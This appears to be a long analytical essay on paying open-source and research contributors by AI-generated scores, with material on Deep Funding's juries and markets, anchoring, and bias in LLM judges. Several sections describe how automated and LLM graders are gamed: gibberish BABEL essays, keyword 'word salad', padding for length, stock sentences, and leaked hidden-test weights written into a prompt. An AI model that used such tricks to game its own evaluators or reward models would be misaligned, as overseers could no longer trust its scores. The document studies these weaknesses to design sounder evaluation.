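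Fixed pay does not have to cover all work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating jobs by how easy they are to measure, and offering stronger rewards in the measurable ones. An open-source funder could pay a bounty for each confirmed bug fix and a flat stipend for maintenance.

### When chasing the score improves the work

Funders want some of the effort people make to raise their scores. Students, for example, can raise an exam mark by studying harder or by cheating. Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to the rules that assess them. Researchers in the field mostly treated every such response as harmful until Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, when a scoring rule can reward useful effort.

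Their main example is a course with a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework mark only. The teacher can still get students to study, because matching the gains from one hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total.

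Studying raises a grade faster than cheating or copying only if the weights are reasonably balanced. Suppose effort turns into marks at a constant rate. An hour of study adds 2 marks to both the test and the other graded piece, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other piece alone. If each piece counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 75%, an hour of cheating adds 2.25, which is more than an hour of study adds. If cheating and copying added 5 marks an hour instead of 3, a student could match an hour of study on both pieces with 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, so no choice of weights would make studying the fastest way to raise the grade.

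Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this exchange rate determines whether a scoring rule can produce the wanted effort. If people can replace that effort with less of something else and do at least as well on every signal, no rule that rewards higher signals will produce it. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the signals is enough.

In the earlier example, twenty minutes of display could replace an hour of real work, so no payment rule based on that score alone could have worked. Suppose the funder adds a second signal, such as whether other projects still depend on the software a year later. An hour of real work adds 1 point to this signal, and an hour of faking it adds only 1.2. Matching an hour of real work on both signals now takes 20 minutes of display and 50 minutes of fakery, or 70 minutes in all. If the second signal counts three times as much as the first, an hour of real work earns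 4, an hour of display earns 3 and an hour of fakery earns 3.6, so real work pays best. The second signal can also be open to gaming, as long as faking it takes enough time and better work improves it.

Funders might prefer to keep the scoring rule secret. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that secrecy may work against human adversaries. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that it lasts, because people learn the rule by watching its decisions, and insiders learn it first. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly understand the rule, which is closer to the situation of people scored by an LLM judge.

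### Nonsense essays and keyword lists

Schools and testing companies scored writing by computer before anyone used an LLM to score contributions. The older programs did not assess meaning. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that e-rater, the scoring engine of the American testing company ETS, scored an essay's vocabulary partly by the length and rarity of its words. It scored development and organisation by counting the essay's sections and measuring their average length. ETS weighted the measures so that the total would match human markers' scores as closely as possible.

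In 2014 Perelman and three students spent four weeks writing BABEL, a program that generated a gibberish essay from up to three keywords. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. All scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's 1,000-word limit. Earlier scoring programs had given the 271-word Gettysburg Address 2s and 3s.

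The BABEL experiment proved that e-rater could give high scores to meaningless essays. It did not test whether real candidates could exploit this in an exam room, where, as Perelman acknowledges, they could not run BABEL. ETS researchers found that replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones raised its score only modestly.

ETS's comparisons of e-rater with human markers provide better evidence about real candidates. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) reports that average scores from e-rater and human markers were almost identical for most groups, but that e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher. Perelman says that gap was over half a point on one of the two GRE essays, and that e-rater scored African Americans lower than human markers did.

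Perelman suspects that e-rater's weakness at spotting errors with "a" and "the" helped Mandarin speakers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bridgeman and colleagues found no such gap for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin. ETS researchers suggested another cause, the coaching schools in mainland China that had students memorise long passages. A human marker might notice that a passage did not quite fit the question, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. Nobody confirmed this explanation, but it is what an adversarial Goodhart effect would look like in a real exam.

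The gap between e-rater's scores and human scores did little harm on the GRE because e-rater only checked the human marks. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report that a limit on how far the two scores could differ kept the gap from hurting candidates' results. They also found that the human markers seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. When features are added up, enough length can make up for a missing argument.

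Gaming the scores was much easier at Edgenuity, an online learning company, and took no technical skill. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* says more than 20,000 American schools were using the company's platform six months into the pandemic. In 2020 a parent whose child had scored 50 out of 100 on a short-answer assignment worked out by trial and error which answers scored well. The Independent quotes her recipe of two full sentences followed by a "word salad" of every keyword that might apply, which earned 100% on every assignment. Other students got full marks by copying the question into the answer box. The education blog Curmudgucation (2020) reports Edgenuity's reply that its algorithms should not "supplant" marking by teachers. Short answers were only a small part of students' work.

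### LLM essay graders

LLMs are much harder to fool with gibberish. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 short answers to questions about workplace and study dilemmas and rescored them with a system built on GPT-5 models. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the test.

Adding a restatement of the scenario made answers 77% longer but didn't change the average score from the LLM-based system. Pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. The same duplication had raised scores from an older, non-LLM program by 0.93 of a point on a six-point scale. The LLM-based system also penalised off-topic answers heavily.

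Adding a stock sentence that promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach did raise the average score, to 3.28. The gain is small, but the sentence fits almost any question about a conflict, and a coaching school could teach it in a minute. Walsh and Ivan tried only one sentence of their own, while a paid candidate would search for the most profitable one.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight LLMs, whose parameters anyone can download, by having them score 1,000 essays by American school pupils on a scale of 1 to 6. Essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores, but only 0.42 with the typical LLM's scores. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of these models reached 0.604 with the human markers. Testing companies usually require 0.70, and two human markers reach about 0.745 with each other. Claude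 Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, so the plausible range is 0.59 to 0.85.

The models also rarely gave scores at the ends of the scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human markers, and they gave essays that people had marked 6 an average of 4.00. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports that ChatGPT gave no 6s on essays from the same collection.

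Rangel and Davalos then tried to predict the human marks from word count alone, using 100 human-marked essays to set the boundaries between marks. Word count reached an agreement of 0.688 with the human marks, higher than any of the 18 LLMs. Combining word count with the average score of the best three LLMs reached 0.758, about as high as the agreement between two human markers.

Combining the LLMs' marks with word count works well in a test of accuracy, but it would be a mistake to pay people by the resulting score. In the version of the formula that Rangel and Davalos print, the score includes 1.39 times the logarithm of the word count, so doubling an essay's length while the LLMs' marks stay the same adds 0.96 of a point before rounding. A pupil who knew this would have a reason to pad the essay. Word count predicts quality well among pupils who have no such reason, but it would become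 a less reliable predictor once the score had consequences.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length to illustrate causal Goodhart in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with any feature that an evaluator learned from ordinary submissions. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) gives two examples, needless technical terms that raise measures of vocabulary and irrelevant references that raise citation counts.

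### Long papers and empty papers

Similar tests in peer review are older and less reassuring. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an empty paper to three AI reviewing systems running on GPT-4o. Two detected that it was empty. The third, LLM Review, wrote a fluent review that praised the paper's "novel methodology" and writing.

They then gave the systems parts of real papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and compared the average ratings out of 10.

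| What the system read | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Everything after the introduction, including the experiments, raised the average rating by only 0.05 to 0.23 points. Individual papers' ratings could still have changed a lot, with good experiments raising some and poor ones lowering others. If they didn't, an author paid by one of these systems would do best to spend their time on the introduction.

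Ye and colleagues also found that longer papers received positive ratings more often, which they interpret as a bias. Their evidence is weaker than Walsh and Ivan's because they compared different papers instead of lengthening the same ones, and the longer papers may have been better. Reviewing systems have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and the recent essay studies found that length swayed LLMs less than it swayed human markers. A current model therefore might not praise an empty paper. It is harder to guess whether it would give proper weight to the experiments, which matters more for payment.

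### Do people and retraining do better?

Defenders of AI scoring can answer that human committees rely on proxies too. In Rangel and Davalos's data, the human markers' scores followed length much more closely than the LLMs' scores did, and reviewers who can see authors' names favour famous authors. People also game human judgement with fashionable topics, flattering citations and friends on the panel. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about incentives applies to any measure that leaves out something important, including human judgement.

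An AI still has two disadvantages compared with human judges. First, a person can notice a trick that nobody warned them about. Perelman recalls that markers at Brooklyn College noticed that a whole batch of placement essays used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph, and recognised the coaching at once. Second, an applicant with access to the same model, or a similar one, can score a hundred drafts overnight and submit the best. Nobody can do that with a committee, whose members differ from one another and change from year to year.

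The second reply is that developers can retrain a learned score once they discover how people are gaming it. ETS did something like this. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) set out to detect BABEL essays inside a working scoring system without flagging genuine ones, and in December 2023 ETS received a patent titled *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*.

Perelman was unimpressed because the updated e-rater flagged the nonsense but still gave it respectable marks. About three-quarters of 20,000 nonsense essays written for what was probably a teachers' exam received 5s. He also expected the detector to miss students who wrote real sentences but had learned the same habits, such as padding and using memorised long words.

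Retraining is a better remedy now that an evaluator can learn from a few dozen new human judgements instead of thousands. But it still happens only after the problem has shown up in what people were paid, and it corrects only what the human markers object to. If the markers also like long essays, retraining on their marks will preserve the reward for length, and people will keep writing long essays to get it.

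### A before-and-after test

Both sides make predictions that a funder could check. Perelman's essays and the Edgenuity answers show that people can get high scores without good work, but they do not show how many contributors would try this or how much real work they would give up. To find out, someone has to measure both the scores and the value of the work before and after payment begins.

A funder could score several hundred projects for a year without tying pay to the scores, then start paying a randomly chosen half by score. The other half would get equal grants, with the same total going to each group. Two years later, experts who had not seen the scores or the grouping would judge what each project had achieved, using evidence that had not been given to the model. The funder would have to use the same version of the model throughout.

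If the opponents are right, scores will rise faster in the group paid by score than in the other group, while later-measured value stays level or falls. If the supporters are right, value will rise along with the scores. The correlation between scores and value is worth tracking but cannot settle the question alone. Suppose one contributor has 10 hours and another has 20, and after payment begins both spend half their time on display. With the numbers used earlier, their scores rise from 10 and 20 to 20 and 40, while their true values fall from 10 and 20 to 5 and 10. They are still ranked correctly, and the second still scores twice as much as the first, but the funder gets half as much real work.

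## The case for AI scores checked by people

ForkLog reports that Buterin proposed an open market of competing models, evaluated by a human jury, instead of a single AI that divides the money. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* sums up the idea as AI for the engine and humans for the steering wheel.

In the simplest version of what supporters call distilled human judgement, a funder with 1,000 projects asks experts to judge 50 of them, picked at random. Many models score all 1,000 without knowing which 50 the experts have. The funder then uses the scores from whichever models came closest to the experts' judgements.

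Experts then have to judge only 5% of the projects, and a model that can be fooled by keyword lists should lose to one that can't. But a model wins by predicting the jury's judgments, so its scores will reproduce the jury's mistakes. The check is also of little use if the jurors take their opinions from the models they are meant to check.

### How Deep Funding works

Deep Funding applies this idea to the open-source software behind Ethereum. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, set out a design that works roughly like this:

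1. Someone maps the software. Ethereum is at the top. Below it are core projects such as the programming language Solidity, and below each core project are its dependencies, the other software it uses.
2. Every link in the map needs a weight, which answers the question "how much of the credit for Y belongs to X?" The weights of one project's dependencies add up to 1. Each core project also needs an originality score, the share of the credit that belongs to its own work. The Brave browser, which began as a modified copy of Chromium, might score 0.2, and Solidity 0.8.
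3. Jurors judge a small part of the map. They see two projects, choose the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is.
4. Models propose weights for the whole map, and their builders earn money according to how well they predict the jury.
5. Money flows down the map. Suppose go-ethereum, one of the programs that run the network, has a weight of 0.1 in a $350,000 round and an originality score of 0.8. It receives $35,000, keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency with a weight of 0.2 gets $1,400.

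The organisers first ran the fourth step as a contest with prizes for the most accurate models. Yeung and colleagues proposed a prediction market instead. In a contest, one person can enter many models and hope that one scores well by luck, and every entrant must weight every project, including those they know nothing about.

In the market, each project has a token that eventually pays out the weight the jury gives it. Someone who buys a token at 0.02 makes a 50% profit if the jury settles on 0.03. The money is normally divided according to the market's prices, not the jury's own figures. For originality scores and dependencies, jurors evaluate a random selection of projects, and traders do not know in advance which ones, so they have to get every price about right.

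Like averaging, a market evens out jurors' individual errors but not their shared ones. If a project's true weight is w and the jurors' average bias towards it is b, the token's expected payout is w + b, and a fully informed trader pushes the price to w + b. Yeung and colleagues hope to bring the price back to w by hiding the bias from traders, for example by keeping the jurors' identities secret until trading ends.

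Hiding names may work against one juror's quirks, but traders can still learn a widely shared preference from earlier answers. Entrants in the contest for GG24, the 24th grant round run by the funding platform Gitcoin, tried to do this. It is a sensible way to predict a jury, whether or not the jury is right. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* kept moving weight towards the top-rated projects, and the score improved at every step, until Solidity had about 37% of the total. Another found that a project's centrality in the dependency graph had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's weights, and dropped it from the model.

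### The trial jury

Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that 45 jurors in the trial made about 650 comparisons over roughly nine months and disagreed about which project should rank higher 40% of the time. Tossing coins would have produced 50% disagreement. The jurors had no training, and the app showed them little more than two projects, a question and a box for the multiplier.

Jurors agreed more often about dependencies than about core projects. Exactly two jurors judged each of 60 pairs of core projects, and they chose the same project 63% of the time. For 28 pairs of dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time. Choosing between two dependencies is often easy because they range from critical cryptography to minor utilities, whereas core projects all matter a great deal. The 63% is close to what the 40% disagreement rate would suggest, but with only 60 pairs, the true rate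 could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 75%.

Even 63% agreement between jurors could be useful. If every pair has a right answer and each juror independently finds it equally often, that rate means a juror is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of three jurors would be right about 85% of the time. But when Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, examined 407 of the trial's comparisons, 78.5% of the pairs had only one juror. Taking longer over a pair made little consistent difference to the answer, so adding jurors would probably help more than giving each juror more time.

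The jurors were worse at saying how much better one project was. Their median answer was 5 times, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, an editor for writing Ethereum programs, which helped give Solidity about 25% of the money. The app did not show jurors how their answers would affect the payments, so nobody knows whether that juror intended this. Gasquez also found that removing one juror, who had made 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by 33.5% on average, while removing any other juror changed them by less than 6%.

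The damage an extreme answer does depends on the formula that combines the answers. If three jurors say that A is 2, 2 and 999 times as valuable as B, minimising squared errors on the logarithms of their answers gives a ratio of 15.9. Huber loss, which limits the pull of extreme answers, gives 3.3 if its threshold is 1 on the natural-log scale. The median is 2. Yeung and colleagues used squared errors for the contest and Huber loss for the market, so the same jury's answers could have produced different weights in each.

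Huber loss did not prevent every odd result. According to Gasquez's notes on the project, also titled *Deep Funding*, in the pilot it gave 30% to the repository that holds Ethereum's proposed standards, more than jurors thought reasonable.

### What the models and traders achieved

Thirty entries competed in the trial contest, and the winning model's weights determined how the money was split among 45 projects. Traders put over $10,000 into a parallel market. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, ten model builders received subsidies to trade, and five made a profit while three made a small loss. The market needed about $44,000 for traders to trade against, and about $38,000 of it came back. The profits are evidence that some builders could predict the jury, which is all they have to do in this market.

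Gasquez had nine LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude, compare pairs of projects using web search. Weights calculated from their 612 comparisons led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data, and adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve the score. This is probably the best evidence for AI proposals in Deep Funding, because the trial app did not show jurors any AI output they could have copied.

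The leaderboard evidence has two weaknesses. The LLMs and the jurors may both have relied on projects' reputations among Ethereum developers. Gasquez also says that just fitting weights to the published jury answers would have earned a place in the top three, although that method could not have scored a new project. The leaderboard was therefore a poor test of whether a model could judge projects the jury had not seen.

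*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest in which 11 models had 36 hours to predict the outcome of GG23, Gitcoin's previous round, which was worth $1.5 million. The best model had an error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. Features that helped predict where donations would go included the number of contributors, the amount each had given in past rounds, and online sentiment. But popular projects are not always the ones that contributed most.

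The retrospective suggests that funders could fall back on a model's predictions if fake accounts distorted a vote. It also concedes that operators with several lists might pick the one that favours their associates. One reader replied that they had seen no demand from funders for simulated rounds.

In GG24, the model that won the trial also helped decide who could take part. It chose 80 of 201 candidate projects, and people removed 27. Another 44 came from the trial, and the operators added their own project, for a total of 98. The jurors compared only projects that got in, so they could not find a valuable project among the 121 the model rejected. By the time of the operators' status update, about 50 people had supplied roughly 500 evaluations, and traders had traded $1,500 in a market that would divide $350,000. The operators planned to settle the market after the next round, GG25.

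The GG24 contest on dependencies shows how easily a hidden test can be exposed. The public leaderboard used the jury's weights for only three of 83 projects, and the organisers published those weights about a week before the contest closed. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* complained that anyone could now get a perfect score. Another studied the answers and wrote a prompt telling the model that three dependencies of Prysm, another program for running Ethereum, should each get about 20%, which was the jury's figure for each. With similar prompts for the other two projects, the entrant's error fell from 0.36 to 0.0753. Checking whether the method worked on other projects would require jury answers that entrants had never seen.

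### AI advice for the jurors

For GG24, Niemerg built a new app called Verdict, which gave jurors much more help. It drew on Gasquez's ranking of the 98 projects, which used chess-style Elo scores. LLMs appear to have produced the ranking, because an entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes Gasquez's published weights as the output of the LLM comparison tool.

For each project, GPT-4o-mini wrote a one-paragraph summary from the project's own description and an AI research report. Its prompt also included the project's place in the ranking and four examples of how the wording should change with a project's importance. Beside each pair, Verdict showed an AI recommendation with a winner, a multiplier and an explanation. The prompt for the recommendation included the answer implied by the ranking and an instruction to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. Because the summaries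 and the recommendation both drew on the same ranking, a juror could not treat agreement between them as independent evidence.

Jurors in the trial had exaggerated differences because they didn't know what a reasonable multiplier looked like. Niemerg meant the recommendation to calibrate them while leaving them free to disagree. Without the ranking, the summaries tended to read like advertisements and made every project sound important. Jurors liked the summaries more than anything else in the app, and several made comparisons they might otherwise have skipped.

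The risk is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Suppose an AI gives a project 40% of the credit and a juror working alone would give it 20%. If seeing the AI's figure moves the juror three-quarters of the way towards it, the juror answers 35%, and the AI appears to be off by 5 points instead of 20. A rival model that gave the project 22%, only 2 points from the juror's unaided estimate, appears to be off by 13 and loses to the first.

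Anchoring also makes jurors agree with each other more often. Suppose that each juror, working alone, would independently side with the AI 60% of the time. Two jurors would then choose the same project in 52% of pairs. If jurors give way to the AI in half the cases where they would have disagreed with it, each sides with it 80% of the time, and two jurors agree in 68% of pairs, even though neither has learned anything more about the projects.

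A good summary can raise agreement for a better reason, by telling jurors facts they did not know. We cannot separate the two effects in the GG24 data, because Verdict gave jurors the ranking and the facts together. The organisers could have kept most of the benefit by leaving the ranking out of the summaries and recording each juror's answer before showing the recommendation.

The problem is worse for dependencies. Maintainers saw a table of their project's dependencies with the AI's weights already filled in, and corrected perhaps four to seven entries. The same weights set the market's opening prices, so a maintainer who left a number unchanged confirmed the opening price. Niemerg writes that the model and the juror tool "ended up reinforcing each other", and counts this as a benefit.

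One entrant treated the pre-filled weights as the "strongest prior" for the jury's answers, reasoning that most jurors probably changed only a few. In another entrant's model, a dependency's rank in the AI's list accounted for 60% of total feature importance. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the model predicted the gap between the AI's weights and the jury's. It shows that the size of the jurors' corrections depended on the rank.

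Maintainers made real corrections. One argued for giving a dependency much more weight because of planned work that the AI had no information about, and the three equal shares of 20% for Prysm look like round numbers that a person chose. The pre-filled table also spared maintainers from comparing long lists full of irrelevant tools, as they had to in the trial. For GG24, an AI agent cut 13,099 possible links between projects and dependencies to 5,314 for about $10 to $15. Using AI to remove irrelevant items seems much safer than using it to suggest the weights, if someone checks a sample of what it removed.

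Niemerg also tried having an LLM imitate the ten most active GG24 jurors. The simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first alphabetically and to give round multipliers such as 5, regardless of what the weights implied. Human jurors in the trial showed almost no order effect overall, though their median multiplier was also 5. Tying the recommendations to the ranking reduced these biases, but the LLM then added little beyond an explanation.

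### A shortage of willing experts

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have more jurors and give them less AI help, but jurors are hard to find. Verdict launched in December 2025 and drew plenty of visitors after Buterin shared it, but only about 20 people completed the whole process in roughly three months. Each had to answer 13 questions that took 2 to 20 minutes apiece, or between 26 minutes and over four hours of unpaid work. The status update reported roughly 200 comparisons of core projects, which could cover at most about 4% of the 4,753 possible pairs.

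The best answers came when Devansh Mehta, who led the programme, spoke with a maintainer in person or on a call. That doesn't scale, and Mehta could influence the answers. A committee of three, including Mehta, decides which judgements have strong enough reasons to count. This should remove careless answers, but it gives three people a lot of power over what the models learn to predict.

Niemerg recommends funding a project only if someone from it completes the evaluation. That would bring in at least 98 well-informed jurors. But they would be competing for the money, because the weights must add up to 1 and marking down a rival leaves more for everyone else. A maintainer who scores their own project's originality also decides how much of its grant to give away. Funders could avoid most of this conflict of interest by paying outside experts, or by having maintainers judge only projects whose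 share cannot affect their own.

### When spot checks deter cheating

Spot checks can also discourage people from cheating in the first place. Yeung and colleagues intend the jury mainly as a deterrent, and expect paid evaluations to be rare because everyone knows that someone could call for one. Whether rare checks are enough depends on four quantities. Let g be what a cheat gains if nobody catches them, L what they lose if someone does, p the chance that a juror checks the item, and d the chance that a juror who checks it recognises the cheating. The expected gain from cheating is

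(1 − p × d) × g − p × d × L

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means that

p × d ≥ g / (g + L)

If g is $1,000 and L is $4,000, the product must be at least 0.2. The amount of checking needed then depends on how good the jurors are at spotting cheats:

| Cheats recognised when checked | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% | 100% |
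| 10% | No amount is enough |

When jurors wrongly penalise honest people, honesty becomes less attractive, so the funder has to check more items. If jurors recognise a quarter of cheats but also penalise 5% of the honest people they check, the funder has to check about 95% of items instead of 80%.

A larger penalty can make up for fewer checks, but only to a point. If jurors check 5% of items and recognise a quarter of the cheats among them, deterring someone who would gain $1,000 by cheating takes a penalty of $79,000 on top of losing the gain. Few grant applicants could pay that, and most have posted no deposit. If cheats lose only what they gained, the jury has to catch every one of them.

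Recognition may be the hardest part to improve, because a carefully reworded description can look just like an honest one. AI help could lower the recognition rate further. If a project's description misleads the model that summarizes it for the juror, the summary will be misleading too, and the juror's check will fail in the same cases as the score.

Deep Funding's market adds a financial penalty, because a project that buys its own tokens at too high a price loses money when the jury reports. That penalty is small if little money is trading. The project with $35,000 and a true originality score of 0.8 would keep another $7,000 if it pushed the price to 1. If it paid an average of 90 cents for tokens that turned out to be worth 80, it would lose 10 cents on each and break even at 70,000 tokens, which would cost $63,000. With $1,500 of trades in the whole market, it might need to buy far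 fewer and so make a profit.

The designers expect other traders to sell to the project and profit from its mistake, but those traders have to notice in time. *Deep Funding* warns that traders may have a reason to manipulate prices at the last minute. Gitcoin lets an evaluator override the market if prices swing sharply or someone suspects manipulation. Focusing checks where something looks wrong means the funder needs fewer of them. Some checks still have to be random, because otherwise a cheat who moves the price slowly will never be checked.

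### A blind jury

The organisers could test whether Verdict's jurors were checking the AI or following it by randomly dividing them into three groups and giving each group the same pairs of projects. One group would see no AI output, another would see factual summaries written without the ranking, and the third would see the summaries and recommendations as Verdict presents them. For some pairs, the organisers would have the recommendation name the lower-ranked project, with an equally confident explanation, and would leave those answers out when calculating payments.

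If jurors follow the reversed recommendations nearly as often as the normal ones, they agree with the AI mostly because of anchoring. If they reject the reversed recommendations, and jurors who see only factual summaries agree with the AI about as often as those who also see recommendations, the AI's advice is probably informing their judgement without replacing it. A separate panel of experts, given several hours for each pair and no AI output, could then test which group's answers were better.

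The test would not need many jurors. Detecting a rise in agreement with the AI from 60% to 80% would take about 80 independent comparisons in each group, or 240 in all, slightly more than the GG24 jurors had made for core projects by the status update. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 360 in each group, and somewhat more if each juror judged several pairs. Until someone runs such a test, a funder can protect the check by keeping a random share of jurors away from all AI output and using only their answers to choose between models.

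## Does the evaluator inherit bias from its training data?

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its answers. This can bias its scores in three ways. The text may cover some contributors much better than others. The model may imitate the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote the text or rated the answers. It may also give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. A gap in scores between two groups doesn't prove bias, because one group may have done better work.

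### Much-cited and little-cited work

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 remembers papers. Niimi asked it to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics without searching the web, then looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

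For the real papers, a program compared GPT-4.1's version of each reference with the true one, giving 1 for a perfect match. The scores correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count, rising by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. Niimi estimates that the model begins to shift from making up details to reproducing memorized ones at around 90 citations. Nearly perfect references appeared from 1,248 citations upwards, but the reference to one paper with 12,218 citations had the wrong journal, year and page numbers.

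GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors, which it rarely got right until a paper had about 1,000 citations. An evaluator that relied on memory could therefore easily give the first author sole credit for joint work. The model's accuracy on publication years was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that it fills in a plausible year for the topic.

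GPT-4.1 chose the papers, and half had more than 818 citations, so the experiment reveals little about papers with few citations. Niimi also tested recall, not scoring. An evaluator given the whole submission can judge the text without having read about its author. But it needs background knowledge to tell whether an idea was new or how many people rely on it, and it has much more of that knowledge for famous work.

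If the evaluator fills gaps in its knowledge of a contribution with what is typical, unfamiliar contributions will get scores close to the average. Suppose the average contribution is worth 5, and the evaluator's scores reflect 90% of a familiar contribution's distance from that average but only 20% of an unfamiliar one's. A contribution worth 9 would score 8.6 if it was familiar and 5.8 if it wasn't, while one worth 1 would score 1.4 or 4.2. Being unknown would therefore lower the scores of people who did excellent work and raise the scores of people who did poor work. Retrieval can supply the missing information only if someone has written about the contribution.

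Having less training text in a language can raise the scores an evaluator gives. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested LLM judges on answers in 23 languages and found that they marked more leniently in languages with less text available for training. With one pass mark for every language, GPT-4.1-mini's pass rates differed by up to 19.6 percentage points between languages, and in a set of eight other judges the gap reached 43 points. Marking was among the most lenient in Hindi and Hebrew, and among the strictest in English and French.

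### Generous ratings in the middle of the scale

Managers rating their staff tend to bunch their ratings near the middle of the scale (central tendency) and to give more high ratings than low ones (leniency). In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini does the same by asking it to rate the 2024 performance of every S&P 500 chief executive. The prompt contained only the person's name and company, so the model had to rely on its training data.

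On an ordinary scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), about 60% of the executives got a 3. Rilke and Sliwka then defined the ratings by rank, so that the worst fifth should get a 1 and the next fifth a 2. GPT-5-mini gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1 and 3.4% a 2. Rating five executives at once spread the scores more, but only 0.8% got a 1.

Published ratings from real companies look much the same. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to avoid low ratings from mostly positive writing about managers, but they did not test this explanation. A lack of information could explain why the ratings cluster, since 3 is the best guess for an unknown executive, but it doesn't explain why the average on the ranked scale was about 3.6. Developers may also have inflated the ratings by training the model to be agreeable.

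GPT-5-mini did better when it had more information. It rated 540 job applications written to five levels of quality. When it rated them five at a time on the ranked scale, it gave each rating to roughly 20% of the applications. But GPT-5-mini had also written the applications, so this partly tests the model's consistency with itself.

The last experiment compared the model directly with people. Workers had typed out text from hard-to-read images on ten pages. Human supervisors saw a worker's result on one page and estimated the percentage correct on all ten, and GPT-5-mini later made the same estimate from the same information. When supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, their ratings were 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. The model's ratings did not change. Its average error was 8.9 points smaller than the supervisors' when there was no bonus and 12.6 points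 smaller when there was one.

GPT-5-mini's ratings almost exactly followed this formula:

42.5 + 0.525 × (x − 42.5)

Here x is the percentage correct on the page the evaluator saw, and 42.5 is the average for all workers, which the prompt supplied. A worker who got 80% on that page received a rating of about 62. This is the correction for luck described earlier. The supervisors made a similar correction on average, but individual supervisors varied widely. A funder can therefore expect an evaluator to be much less lenient when it has measurements and a known average than when it relies on general impressions.

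### Nationality, region and income

Prejudice is harder to correct than leniency because it affects only some people. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich tested for it in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and China's DeepSeek Reasoner, wrote statements on 24 controversial topics and rated how much they agreed with the statements. Some prompts named no source, while others attributed the statement to another AI or to a person of a particular nationality.

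UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study that collected 192,000 assessments from four models. When the prompt named no source, the models' assessments matched more than 90% of the time. When it attributed the same text to "a person from China", all four models, including DeepSeek's, agreed with the text much less. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75%.

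A nationality label can therefore change a judgement even when the text stays the same. But the 75% figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a software project, because the models were rating their agreement with political claims. A claim about Taiwan can mean something different depending on who makes it, which is less true of code.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, August 2026) tested five models in a setting closer to academic life. Each model played a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North (a group of mostly rich countries) and one from the Global South. The test covered 2,560 pairs of countries, each in both orders.

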